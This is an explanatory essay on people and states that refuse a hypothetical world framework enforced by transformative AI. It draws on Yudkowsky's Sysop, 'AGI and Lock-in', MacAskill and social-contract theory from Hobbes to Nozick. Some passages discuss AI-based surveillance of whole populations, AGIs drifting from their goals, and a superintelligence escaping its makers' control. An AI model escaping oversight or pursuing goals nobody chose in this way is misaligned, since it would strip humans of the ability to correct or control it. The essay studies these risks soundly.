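# Holdouts and non-signatories to a framework enforced by transformative AI

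## What a holdout is, and what an AI-enforced framework would demand

A holdout is a person, community or state that refuses to agree to a set of rules meant to bind everyone. Philosophers have argued about holdouts for centuries, mostly by asking what authority a ruler has over someone who never agreed to be ruled, if that authority comes from the agreement of the ruled. Nobody has had to answer completely, because no government has ever covered the whole world or seen everything inside its own borders. People who refused to join could often move away, keep quiet, or live somewhere too poor and remote to be worth governing.

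Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, might close those gaps. Suppose most of the world's governments adopt a few basic rules and hand enforcement to AI systems that nobody can evade or overpower. A farming community in a remote valley declines to join. It has no quarrel with its neighbours and makes no weapons, but it does not want machines watching it. The founding governments could pay it to accept, cut it off from dangerous materials, or enrol it against its will, and the community could not prevent any of these. Its refusal may still matter morally, but it is hard to say how much.

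### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early, blunt version of the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. His "Sysop" is a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People may ask the Sysop for anything that does not break certain "citizenship rules". It would refuse, for example, requests to kill someone, to take more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, or to upload a person (move their mind onto a computer) against their will.

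His case for a single enforcer draws on Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives in separate computer worlds called polises. If weapons are stronger than shields, a single aggressor is enough to start a war. If shields are stronger, the ruler of one polis can create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside can stop it. The arrangement would also be hard to reach safely. If every new superintelligence founds a polis on its own terms, most may turn out well, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and conquer everyone who is not already behind strong defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. A single enforcer underneath all the communities would remove these dangers, provided that it works.

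Yudkowsky foresaw that some people would decline the new life. He called them pedestrians and thought it fair to leave them the Earth. But the Sysop spreads its machinery over the planet before anyone chooses between staying behind and uploading with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. It keeps a presence among those who stay, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", so that nobody sets up a torture world or builds an AI to torment on a home computer. In a footnote, he imagines someone who loathes interference and never notices any until trying to turn some of their own matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, which produces an "illegal operation" error. Pedestrians can therefore refuse the benefits but not the Sysop. Whether anyone could ever leave a Sysop is a further problem.

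He offered all this as personal opinion, and his case depended on predictions. He would accept many independent civilisations instead if somebody showed that the dangers were unreal, or that the frustration of people who "just plain hate Sysops" would outweigh the frustration of people trapped in the torture worlds. He would therefore count objectors' frustration when choosing between the two arrangements, but would not give objectors a say in the choice.

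No AI that enforces such a framework exists. Companies write "constitutions" for their AI models, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, discussed the revised constitution for the model Claude that January. Such a document guides one company's product and imposes no duties on people who have never used it.

### What AI enforcement could change

Human states already use irresistible force to back their claims over nearly everybody and nearly all habitable land, as Simmons (1999) observed in *Justification and Legitimacy*. An AI-enforced framework would add little to what is claimed, but it might change how much of it the Enforcer could enforce. The Enforcer is the AI systems that detect and stop breaches, together with whoever directs them. These ideas about AI enforcement are conjecture by writers who assume AI systems that nobody has built yet.

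The first requirement is detection. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, defined there as an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) could keep an institution in power. In the extreme case, the institution assigns one loyal AI to watch each person it cannot rely on. The paper uses prices from 2022, when eight of Nvidia's A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour. Together, those chips probably match or exceed the computing speed of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching all of humanity would cost several times the world's annual economic output. The argument therefore depends heavily on computation getting cheaper, as it has in the past, by somewhere between 6 and 300 times a decade.

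According to the same paper, an institution would need far less than a watcher for every person. To stay dominant, it would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or secretly leaving to settle empty parts of space. The paper's main uncertainty on this point is whether hackers could do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. A watcher may also fail to understand what a much more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to forbid any AI better than its own.

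The second change concerns territory. Simmons mentions that today's states have isolated or largely ignored districts whose inhabitants have no meaningful dealings with the state. A Sysop would, by definition, have no such districts. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would achieve much the same by forbidding unauthorised space travel, at least until it had taken the accessible parts of space for itself.

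An AI-enforced framework could also last a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill explains how in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the research institute Forethought's summary of his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Decision-makers write a constitution and train an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it. They give that AGI the power to do so and store copies of it in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all. Because working AGIs learn and may drift from their original goals, someone occasionally reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means, and he thinks the arrangement could run indefinitely. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, such an institution could last at least millions of years if a large majority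 of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

It is hard to say how seriously to take this. MacAskill writes that he is not very confident such things will happen. *AGI and Lock-in* argues mainly for feasibility and says little about likelihood, and it concedes that humanity did not yet know how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If that problem stays unsolved while AI grows more powerful, the probable alternative, according to the paper, is rule by AI systems with goals nobody chose, which is much worse than weak enforcement. A permanent institution also need not be rigid, since it could make revolution impossible and still let people change its rules by voting.

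*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if AI systems do every task the institution needs, people cannot harm it by doing nothing. The paper does not apply this point to holdouts, but it bears directly on them. A tax strike or a mass refusal to serve can bring down a human government but would not affect the Enforcer, so holdouts would lose the bargaining power that refusal has usually given them. Members, however, could no longer justify conscripting holdouts by claiming that the whole scheme would collapse without them.

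### An example framework and three holdouts

A framework is a short set of basic rules meant to bind everyone while leaving other choices open. The example framework is an invention, with terms fixed so that arguments have something definite to work on. It has four rules:

1. Nobody attacks anyone else.
2. Nobody makes or keeps weapons that could cause mass casualties.
3. Nobody builds or runs a superintelligence without outside supervision.
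4. Anyone may leave the community they live in.

Members also let the Enforcer monitor them, pay a yearly contribution towards its cost, and get a vote on amendments.

The rules have different justifications. The first forbids attacking people, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong whether or not the attacker has signed anything. The second and third forbid possessing something dangerous before it has hurt anybody. The fourth protects individuals from their own community and draws on a particular picture of the good society. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a world of many different communities instead of a single ideal one. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, revives that picture for a world after AGI and considers what could spoil it. One possibility is that every community seals itself off, with AI-policed digital borders that screen each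 piece of incoming information, until nobody can get out. Rule four defends against this, but it does much less against the other possibility he raises, that communities design their members so that they never want to leave.

Three hypothetical holdouts refuse this framework. The first is a person who lives alone on remote land, trades with nobody and owns nothing more dangerous than an axe. The second is a community of 5,000 on its own land. It says it keeps all four rules, and it would even pay the contribution, but its faith forbids it to live under observation. The third is a state of 20 million people with large data centres. Its government intends to train very advanced AI in them and will not let foreigners supervise the work.

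These holdouts refuse different things. The state refuses a rule. The community accepts the rules but refuses part of what membership involves. The solitary individual has never broken a rule but refuses membership altogether, including the vote. Someone else may accept the rules and the monitoring but refuse to pay, on the ground that he never asked for the service.

In practice, it can be hard to separate refusing a rule from refusing membership. Suppose the community says it has no weapons laboratory. The Enforcer can confirm this only by looking inside, which the community has refused to allow. The Sysop watches everybody and asks nothing else of those who stay behind, but to the community this amounts to imposing the part of membership it objected to. The severity of the conflict depends partly on what can be detected from outside. A large data centre draws so much power that outsiders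 can find it without going in, but a small laboratory for growing a pathogen is much easier to hide. If sensors at the edge of the valley could rule out a laboratory, the community could show that it was following the rule without giving up its privacy.

A state raises a problem that the other two holdouts mostly don't, because its government speaks for people who may disagree with it. *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy* (van der Vossen, 2012) distinguishes a state's internal right to rule its subjects from its external right to keep outsiders out of its domestic affairs. Suppose 8 million of the 20 million would like to join. The government's refusal may then be a reason for foreign governments not to interfere, without settling whether those citizens must accept it. The community of 5,000 has the same problem on a smaller scale if a few of its members would welcome the monitoring.

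### Motives and responses

Holdouts also differ in why they refuse. A sincere holdout objects to the terms, while a strategic one wants more in return for agreeing. The difference matters when anyone proposes to pay holdouts, because paying one strategic holdout encourages others to refuse. One rough test is to remove what the holdout objects to. If members offer a community yearly visits by human inspectors instead of continuous monitoring, a sincere community should either move closer to joining or explain what is still wrong. A strategic one will find a new objection and press it less as the offered payment rises. The test is unreliable because sincere people can have several objections, and a cabinet of twenty ministers will usually include both sincere and strategic holdouts.

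Besides leaving a holdout alone, the members have three possible responses.

- *Compensation* is what members owe to someone whose liberty they restrict. They might close the community's chemistry workshop as too dangerous, and then pay the community what the closure costs it.
- *Quarantine* restricts a holdout's contacts or capabilities because of the risk it poses, without making it a member. Members might refuse to sell the state advanced chips, or stop gene-synthesis machines at the entrance to the valley.
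- *Forced inclusion* subjects the holdout to every duty of membership against its will. The solitary individual wakes up to a sensor in the trees, a bill and a ballot paper.

Members can combine these, for instance by quarantining the community and compensating it for lost trade. Their choice also affects the signatories. Simmons holds that consent binds only if it is free and informed. If refusal brings ruin, a signature is weak evidence that the signatory agreed, so harsh treatment of the few holdouts also casts doubt on the majority's consent.

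### Consent, justification and legitimacy

Consent takes several forms. Actual consent is agreement that a person has given, and it may be express, as when the head of a household signs the framework after reading it. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. If the solitary individual began to sell furs in a market that the Enforcer protects, the members might say that he had tacitly accepted their rules. Hypothetical consent is agreement a person would give under stated conditions. The founders might argue, for example, that the community would accept monitoring if it knew the true odds of an engineered plague. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, explains why so many philosophers have moved from actual to hypothetical consent. Hume had objected that real states neither arose from their subjects' agreement nor rest on it, so a theory that requires actual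 consent seems to leave every state without authority. But a person can be said to consent hypothetically even when he has plainly refused.

Simmons separates justification from legitimacy, which this move tends to run together. Justifying a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable on balance and better than the feasible alternatives to having a state. Legitimacy is a right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not. He compares the state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and scrupulous with its willing customers without having a right to have you as a customer. The same could hold for the example framework. If it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this century from one in ten to one in a hundred for a modest fee, it may well be justified. But it still has had no dealings with the solitary individual that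 would entitle it to charge him.

On this view, legitimacy has to be settled separately for each person. A framework can have full authority over a woman who signed it and none over her brother who didn't. General approval doesn't prove legitimacy either. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, treat a government as legitimate when its subjects believe it is. Simmons replies that a state could then manufacture its own legitimacy by indoctrination or mind control. With the technology Ramsahoye imagines, that would no longer be far-fetched, and an Enforcer might do very well in opinion polls because it had manipulated its subjects.

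Not everyone accepts the distinction. Followers of Kant tend to think that whatever justifies a state also gives it authority over the people in its territory. Others use "legitimacy" to mean only a permission to coerce, with no matching duty to obey. That permission might be all an Enforcer needs to stop the solitary individual from building a bomb.

Even on Simmons's strict view, the holdout has the ordinary moral duty not to harm others, and a state may resist active efforts to undermine it. But the state may not treat a mere refusal to take part as an attack. This view fits the solitary individual easily, and the community fairly well if what it says about itself is true. It is harder to apply to the state of 20 million, because an AI system still in training has attacked nobody, but if it turns out to be a superintelligence that its makers cannot control, the framework's members may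 get no later chance to respond.

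## What Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau say about people who do not sign

The idea that rulers get their authority from an agreement among the ruled is best known from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). All three men thought that a holdout could not stop the others from making the agreement, but they differed over how the others could then treat him.

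### Hobbes: submit or stay at war

Hobbes argued that where people live with no common power over them, there is no law, and without law nothing is unjust. In that condition everyone has a right to everything, even to another person's body, so nobody is safe, however strong or wise. Hobbes concluded that people should seek peace as far as they have hope of it, and may otherwise use every advantage of war.

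People escape this condition by promising one another that whoever most of them choose will act for them all. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes gives two arguments about the man who voted against the winner, and only one of them depends on anything the man has done.

That argument applies to people who came to the assembly. By joining it voluntarily, a man showed that he meant to accept the majority's decision, and so tacitly promised to. If he then protests, he breaks his promise, which is unjust. In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes explained that attendance must carry this commitment because people's wills differ so much that a crowd has no will unless each person agrees beforehand to treat the majority's decision as everyone's.

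This argument is reasonable when applied to someone who wanted a sovereign but preferred another candidate. It is weaker when applied to someone who came to argue that there should be no sovereign, since he was disputing the procedure rather than taking part in it. In the example, the argument might apply to the state of 20 million if its delegates attended the founding conference, voted on every draft and walked out when they lost, but it doesn't apply to the solitary individual, who never attended.

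Hobbes's other argument does not depend on a promise, so it also applies to someone who never made one. Whether or not a man belongs to the assembly, and whether or not anyone asks for his consent, he must submit or be "left in the condition of war he was in before", where anybody may destroy him without injustice. The members gave up their right to everything only towards one another, so they never acquired a duty to spare him. Hobbes writes in *De Cive* that the rest found the city without the dissenter and keep their original right of war against him. Using that right is not a punishment for refusing, since they held it before he refused.

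By the same reasoning, the solitary individual does nothing unjust either if he hides from the Enforcer or fights it with his axe. Hobbes gives him a strong reason to submit but no duty to. Hobbes also held that a promise made out of fear still binds, so the individual would count as having joined if he gave in to the threat.

In a later chapter, *Of Punishments and Rewards*, Hobbes says that a sovereign who punishes an innocent subject breaks the law of nature. But the sovereign may inflict any harm on an innocent man who is not a subject, if it benefits the commonwealth and breaks no earlier covenant. The Enforcer could seize the individual's land for a radar station, and the individual could not complain of injustice. Members could not either, because Hobbes holds that each subject is the author of everything the sovereign does. A sovereign can therefore act iniquitously towards a subject,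 but not unjustly. By signing, a member gains a sovereign with reasons to protect him.

A Hobbesian could still argue for leaving the individual alone. The right to make war covers enemies whom the commonwealth judges able to hurt it, and a man with an axe cannot hurt people whom an irresistible Enforcer protects. Hobbes also thought reason required both sides to seek peace where they could get it. He allowed that a covenant can stop a non-subject from being an enemy, so the individual might agree to a truce without joining. But the commonwealth decides who is dangerous, and only the commonwealth could enforce the truce. Hobbes thought covenants that nobody can enforce were just "words and breath". His argument started from people who could all kill one another, and it is much less persuasive as a justification for war by a party that nobody can threaten.

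### Locke: outside the society, under natural law

Locke agreed that founding a society leaves the refuser in the state of nature, but he had a different view of that state. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he writes that people are by nature free, equal and independent, and that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. He adds that any number of people may unite, because this does not injure the freedom of the rest, who stay in "the liberty of the state of nature".

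Locke holds that once a society exists, its majority decides for everyone who joined, but for no one else. He favours majority rule because illness, business and differences of opinion make unanimity next to impossible, and a society that required it for every decision would dissolve almost as soon as it formed. A woman who signed the example framework must therefore accept an amendment she voted against, but her brother, who did not sign, need not. Varden points out that, for Locke, people enter civil society out of prudence, because life outside it is insecure. Others may think the brother foolish for staying out, but that does not entitle them to force him in.

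In the second chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that people outside society are still bound by a law, because reason forbids anyone to harm another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions". He reasons that a law nobody enforces would be useless, so everyone may enforce this one. Anyone may punish an offender in proportion to the offence, severely enough to leave the offender worse off for committing it and to deter others. Only the victim also has a right to reparation, though others may help collect it.

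Locke expected readers to find this strange, and asked them how else a government could punish a foreigner. English lawmakers have no authority over an American Indian, who never agreed to their laws. If England may still punish him for a murder he commits there, it must be using a power that any person naturally has over any other. The Enforcer would be in the same position towards a holdout, so it could do to him only what a private person might rightly do.

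Natural law includes rule one, so the Enforcer could stop the solitary individual from attacking anyone and punish him if he did. It also includes part of rule four, the right to leave one's community. If the community of 5,000 locked up a young woman who had never agreed to belong to it, the framework's members could come to her aid without the community's signature. Her parents might not have the same right to leave, because Locke thought that anyone who expressly joins a commonwealth belongs to it for good, unless its government dissolves or publicly releases him. If the community counts as a commonwealth, rule four gives its adult members a freedom that Locke would have denied them.

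Rules two and three are harder to derive, because they forbid having or building something before it has hurt anyone. Locke says that everyone, by his right to preserve mankind, may restrain "or where it is necessary, destroy things noxious to them", but he is discussing offenders, who have already broken natural law. A Lockean must either show that keeping a lethal pathogen in a shed already wrongs the neighbours, or extend the right of restraint to people who have not yet wronged anyone. Nozick later revised Locke's theory partly to deal with such risks.

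The Enforcer could not bill the individual, since he never agreed to pay. Nor could it fix a sensor to his trees just to check on him. According to Locke, only reparation and restraint justify harming someone, and neither applies to a man who has broken no law. It is less clear whether the Enforcer could watch him from orbit. Doing so takes nothing from him, and Locke does not list privacy among the things natural law protects. The community of 5,000, whose only objection is to being observed, would have to argue that constant observation injures its liberty.

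Locke conceded that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves, and he thought government the proper remedy. But he added that an absolute monarch also judges his own case. He thought this worse than the state of nature, where a man who judges badly is "answerable for it to the rest of mankind". This weakness in Locke's scheme matters more as the enforcer gets stronger. The Enforcer would be both a party and the judge in a dispute with the solitary individual. If nearly everyone has joined and nobody can overpower it, nobody can hold it to account unless the members set up a court that hears outsiders and can overrule it.

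All this also assumes that the individual's land lies outside every government's territory. Locke held that anyone who owns land in a government's territory, lodges there for a week or merely travels its roads must obey its laws while he does so, although this does not make him a member. If a government that has signed the framework already rules the valley, the individual must therefore obey its laws even though he is not a member. Locke would let him sell his land and found a new commonwealth in a free and unpossessed part of the world, but he could do this only if such a place existed.

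### Rousseau: foreigners among citizens

Rousseau relied on residence even more heavily. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he writes that the social compact is the only law that needs unanimous consent, because everyone is born free and nobody may make a man a subject without his consent. People who oppose the compact do not void it. They are only left out of it, and become "foreigners among citizens". The compact therefore needs unanimity only among those who agree to it, which is easy to reach.

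The founders would probably still have to ask everyone, which Hobbes thought unnecessary. Alexandra Oprea (2024), in *Rousseau on Voting and Electoral Laws*, argues that Rousseau saw universal suffrage as necessary for establishing a political community. Rousseau also distrusted unanimity that comes from fear. He gives the example of Roman senators under the emperor Otho, who made a deafening noise while cursing his rival Vitellius so that, if Vitellius came to power, he would not know what each of them had said. Members of an assembly voting in front of an Enforcer could not hide what they said in this way.

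Founders also could not use an emergency to avoid the need for consent. Rousseau let urgency reduce the majority required for ordinary laws, down to a margin of one vote when a decision cannot wait, but he made no such exception for the compact. An emergency might help the members pass an amendment quickly, but it could not make anyone a member without their consent.

Rousseau treats people who oppose the founding of the state as foreigners, but he does not say how long they remain so. Once the state exists, he says, residence constitutes consent, and to live in its territory is to submit to the sovereign. This rule may be meant only for later arrivals, in which case the original opponents remain foreigners for life. Or it may apply to the original opponents too, in which case those who are still there when the state begins have consented by staying and are no longer foreigners.

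The second reading would be worse for him than Locke's rule about residents. Rousseau holds that a citizen consents to all the laws, including those he opposed. In his view, citizens vote on whether a proposal fits the general will, which is the constant will of all the members, and a citizen who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about it. If residence made the individual a citizen, the founders could tell him that he had really wanted the sensor in his trees.

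Staying in a place shows agreement only if a person could have gone somewhere else. If someone could have moved to the next country and didn't, others may reasonably infer something from that choice. When a framework covers the whole world, everyone lives inside it, whether they admire it, hate it or have never heard of it, so their residence is no evidence of what they think.

Rousseau saw part of this problem. In a footnote he limits the residence rule to free states, because elsewhere family, property, necessity, violence or the lack of a refuge may keep a man in a country against his will, and then living there does not imply consent. A defender of the example framework might reply that it resembles a free state, since it has four rules and otherwise leaves people to live as they like. That reply addresses violence but not the lack of a refuge, which traps people under mild governments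 as well as cruel ones. If so, by Rousseau's own test, living under the framework does not imply consent, and the solitary individual remains a foreigner among citizens.

### Enemy, outsider with rights, resident foreigner

Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau each give a holdout a different status, so compensation, quarantine or forced inclusion by members would count as a different kind of act under each theory.

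| Status | Compensation | Quarantine | Forced inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Members owe him nothing | Allowed whenever it benefits the members | Members may threaten him with war until he submits |
| Outsider with rights | Members owe him reparation if they harm him and he has broken no natural law | Members may refuse to deal with him, but may restrain him only for an offence | Forbidden |
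| Resident foreigner | No settled rule | Allowed under laws that apply to everyone in the territory | Forbidden, unless he stays when he could have left |

For a state, the choice between enemy and outsider matters most. Locke thought all rulers of independent governments are in a state of nature towards one another, even when they are allied. The state of 20 million would therefore be an outsider with rights, and members would need to show that training an unsupervised superintelligence is already an offence before they disabled its data centres. On Hobbes's view, they would need only to judge the state capable of hurting them.

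The signatories might prefer to pay a strategic holdout to stop. Hobbes warns against such payments in *Of Punishments and Rewards*, where he says that benefits a sovereign gives a powerful subject out of fear are sacrifices, not rewards, and encourage more extortion. He was writing about subjects, but the warning applies just as well to a holdout outside the commonwealth.

Resident foreigner seems the mildest of the three statuses for a solitary individual, since he could expect the law's protection and nobody would call him an enemy. But he would have no vote, so if the territory's law includes monitoring and a yearly contribution, he would be subject to both with less say than if the members had forced him to join. A worldwide framework also couldn't send him home if it found him troublesome, as an ordinary state can, because no territory would be outside it.

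## Nozick's argument for restraining independents

Locke's outsider may enforce his own rights, and others may restrain him only once he has broken natural law. This leaves open what they may do about an outsider who has wronged nobody but whose way of enforcing his rights frightens them. Suppose somebody steals the outsider's firewood. He consults tea leaves, concludes that the thief is a trader who belongs to the framework, and sets out to collect what he is owed. He has a right to recover the wood from whoever stole it, but that may not be the trader.

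In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls someone who joins no protective agency and enforces his own rights an independent. Nozick wanted to show that a state could restrain independents without violating anyone's rights, even if they had never agreed to it. He was arguing against anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who held that every state violates rights because it forcibly stops anyone else from offering the same protection.

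### From hired guards to a minimal state

Nozick's argument is spread over several chapters with many digressions. Its main steps are these:

1. As Locke held, people without a government may enforce their own rights. They may also appoint agents to do this.
2. People hire agencies to protect them. In each area, one agency or federation of agencies ends up with nearly all the customers, and this need not violate anyone's rights.
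3. Everyone may resist a procedure of justice that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair.
4. An agency may use this right on behalf of its clients, but it has no rights that individuals lack.
5. The dominant agency may therefore stop independents from using such procedures on its clients, and it has to rely on its own judgement of which procedures those are.
6. Independents have the same right against the agency. But only the agency is strong enough to impose its judgement on everyone else, so it has a monopoly in fact, though not by right.
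7. People who forbid a risky act that might have turned out harmless must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages.
8. The agency therefore owes protection against its own clients to the independents it restrains. When it provides this, it becomes a minimal state.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* explains the second step by how protection differs from other goods. A second-best car can still satisfy its owner, but a second-best protection agency is a poor buy if it loses to the best one. When two agencies fight over their clients' disputes, one may keep winning until the other's customers leave. Each may instead win near its own headquarters, so customers move or switch agencies. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree on a common court of appeal. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area comes under one system without anyone planning it.

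The right to resist unknown procedures has limits. A person may demand enough information to judge whether a procedure is reliable and fair. If he finds that it is, he must accept its use, though he may still resist a particular verdict if he is innocent. He also has to tolerate procedures slightly riskier than his own, since otherwise everyone could forbid everyone else's. And he has no right to approve procedures before they are used on him. If he did, a criminal who approved of none could rightfully punish anyone who tried to punish him.

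After the sixth step the agency is what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state, which controls the use of force against its clients but protects only those who pay. It owes independents compensation, usually free or cheap protection against its paying clients, and providing this turns it into a minimal state. Nozick thought that a state must protect everyone in its territory. Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, disagrees because Germany in the late 1930s left many people unprotected and was still a state. If Roark is right, the ultraminimal state is already a state, and the last two steps affect only whether it is a just one.

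### Only in dealings with clients

This argument lets the agency do little. Nozick writes that its domain "does not extend to quarrels of nonclients among themselves". Two independents may settle a dispute by reading tea leaves, fighting a duel or asking a village elder, and the agency has no right to stop them.

The example framework goes further than this, because its first rule forbids anyone to attack anyone. If one member of the community of 5,000 beats another, and neither has joined the framework, the Enforcer can't justify stepping in as a way to protect its clients. It could help if the victim asked, since anyone may help a person who asks for it. A plague is different, because it would spread beyond the people in the dispute and could reach the Enforcer's clients.

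The argument also assumes that clients hired the agency themselves, but most of the framework's members would belong because their governments signed. A woman whose government signed over her objections has not given the Enforcer her right to resist unreliable procedures, so on Nozick's premises it cannot claim to be using that right for her.

### Why not let people take risks and pay afterwards?

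An agency could let independents do as they liked and require them to compensate anyone they harmed. Nozick considers this policy for harmful acts in general and gives several reasons against it.

Some injuries, such as death, cannot be compensated. Others cause fear even when payment is certain. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. If he told many people the same thing, he might compensate those whose arms he broke, but the rest would get nothing for their month of fear. Nozick contrasts this with being told that someone may borrow your car and will fully compensate you for the inconvenience, which is annoying but not frightening.

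Payment afterwards may also fail to deter. Suppose a wrongdoer gains G if he gets away with it. If someone catches him, he pays compensation C to the victim, suffers distress D from his arrest and trial, and pays the costs E of finding and trying him. With a probability p of capture, the prospects for deterrence are poor when

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

Suppose someone would gain $1,000 from a wrongful act if they escaped and lose $2,000 if they were caught. With a one in five chance of capture, their expected gain is $800 and their expected loss is $400. If the Enforcer caught nine in ten wrongdoers, the expected gain would fall to $100 and the expected loss would rise to $1,800. Better detection therefore weakens this reason for banning an act outright. It doesn't help people who would die in a plague, or people who live in fear because their neighbour is allowed to culture a pathogen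 that could cause one.

Nozick limits when people may act against a possible future wrong. On pre-emptive attack, he starts from the common view that a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to invade, but not at one that is merely growing stronger and might invade some day. He thinks the difference is whether the neighbour still has to make another wrong decision. On his view, others may not forbid an act that is harmless unless the person later decides to do wrong, except when the act is already part of a plan to do that wrong.

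What members may do to the state of 20 million therefore depends on exactly what the danger is. If the fear is that its government will use a powerful AI to conquer its neighbours, the government still has to decide on conquest, and members may not destroy the data centres beforehand unless it is training the AI for that purpose. If the fear is that the AI will escape its makers' control, this could happen without any further wrong decision by the government, so members can treat the training itself as a risk to them, as they could treat a leaking pathogen laboratory. The same distinction applies to the framework's second rule. Nozick's principle supports a ban on keeping the vial more clearly than a ban on keeping the warhead, because a vial can break by itself, while a warhead in a well-kept silo mostly needs somebody to launch it.

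### Rothbard: where does prohibiting risk stop?

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard argued that once people may use force against mere risk, there is no natural limit to its use. Drinkers commit more crimes and cause more road accidents than sober people, so a government could ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could also confine whole groups with high crime rates to comfortable camps. Rothbard would allow force only against someone openly committing aggression. He also thought risk could be measured only where the same kind of event recurs many times, as with a roulette wheel.

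Nozick admitted that he could not find a principled way, within a theory of natural rights, to determine how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. A threshold based on expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) has no obvious level, because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates rights.

The best reply is that some limits exist even without an exact line. In an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the philosopher Eric Mack reads Nozick as dividing risks into three levels. Others must tolerate small risks, may forbid very large ones without compensation, and may forbid those in between only if they compensate the person they restrain. Mack gives the example of a huge dead tree on a neighbour's land with a 10 per cent chance of falling on your house in a storm. You can insist that he take it down, but you may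 have to pay the tree surgeon. Having to pay discourages people from banning things out of nervousness. Nozick's rule about further wrong decisions also blocks a ban on alcohol based on the crimes drinkers might choose to commit, but not one based on drunken accidents.

Taken literally, Rothbard's own standard would make the framework's members wait for an overt attack with an engineered virus before acting, which might be too late. But his point about measurement is strong when applied to superintelligence. We have no record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that an unsupervised superintelligence escapes control, so any estimate would be a judgement, and the Enforcer would be acting on its own judgement. The duty to compensate would also do little to restrain an Enforcer backed by most of the world's economy.

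### Barnett: are there procedural rights?

The legal theorist Randy Barnett denied that people have rights to particular procedures. Rothbard, who relied on Barnett's critique, argued that a genuine right requires only that others not interfere, whereas a careful trial requires skilled people to conduct it. He also cited the philosopher Jeffrey Paul, who argued that a right to a fair procedure implies a right to a fair procedure for choosing it, and so on without end.

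The difficulty is clearer when the client is guilty. Suppose the trader did steal the firewood and the tea leaves happened to identify him. Roark holds that a victim may use force to recover what a wrongdoer owes him, and that anyone who prevents this wrongs the victim. If so, it is hard to see which of the trader's rights the individual violates by taking his own wood back.

Nozick argues that a person who punishes someone without good grounds for thinking him guilty acts wrongly even if he is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that this alone does not show that others may stop the punisher. Punishing a guilty man without good grounds may be reckless and morally bad without violating his rights, and Nozick needs it to be equivalent to a rights violation.

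A defender can answer Rothbard's complaint about skilled labour fairly easily. The trader can claim only that nobody may seize him or his goods before finding decent evidence, without claiming that anyone owes him a trial. Others can respect that claim by doing nothing. The guilty client is harder to deal with. Nozick notes that an agency usually doesn't know whether its client is guilty, so it may hold off the punishment while it investigates, then allow it if the charge is true. That supports stopping the individual at the trader's door while someone looks for the wood, but it gives much weaker support for punishing him because he came.

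Mack finds a different basis in Nozick's text, the agency's right to assure itself that other people's procedures are about as safe as its own. The agency may therefore ask to inspect those procedures and treat anyone who refuses as unreliable. But Mack criticises Nozick for calling people "unreliable" both when their methods are dangerous and when they merely refuse inspection. The community of 5,000 might belong to the second group, since its courts could be excellent but its faith forbids it to let the Enforcer watch them. The reason for restraining it would then be that the Enforcer knows too little about its courts, and that reason would disappear if the Enforcer could learn enough from published judgments or a visiting human lawyer.

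### Childs: the process in reverse

The anarchist Roy Childs, as quoted by Rothbard, accepted Nozick's minimal state for the sake of argument and imagined a new agency that copies all the state's procedures and lets the state watch its trials. The state can't call these procedures too risky without condemning its own. The new agency is also cheaper, because the state has to pay for spying on its rival and for compensating the people it restrains. Customers leave the state, which then saves money by ending compensation and so becomes ultraminimal again. More agencies copy the newcomer and build up good records. Eventually the state stops inspecting them and becomes one firm among many, so a series of voluntary steps has led to anarchy.

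Mack's work suggests a reply. An agency that must open its procedures to the dominant agency, and drop any that the dominant agency dislikes, is its dependent affiliate. Ten such affiliates would leave the monopoly in place, just as ten franchised restaurants can belong to one chain. Customers also have a reason to stay with the largest agency, because disputes between customers of the same agency are cheaper to settle.

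It also matters what Nozick was trying to prove. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, separates the claim that a minimal state *could* arise without violating rights from the claim that it *would*. Childs's story damages the second, since a state that tends to dissolve is an unlikely result of free choice. It leaves the first alone, because a state's possible collapse does not show that it wronged anyone while it lasted. (Warren thinks the weaker claim fails too, mainly because he doubts Nozick's principles about risk and compensation.)

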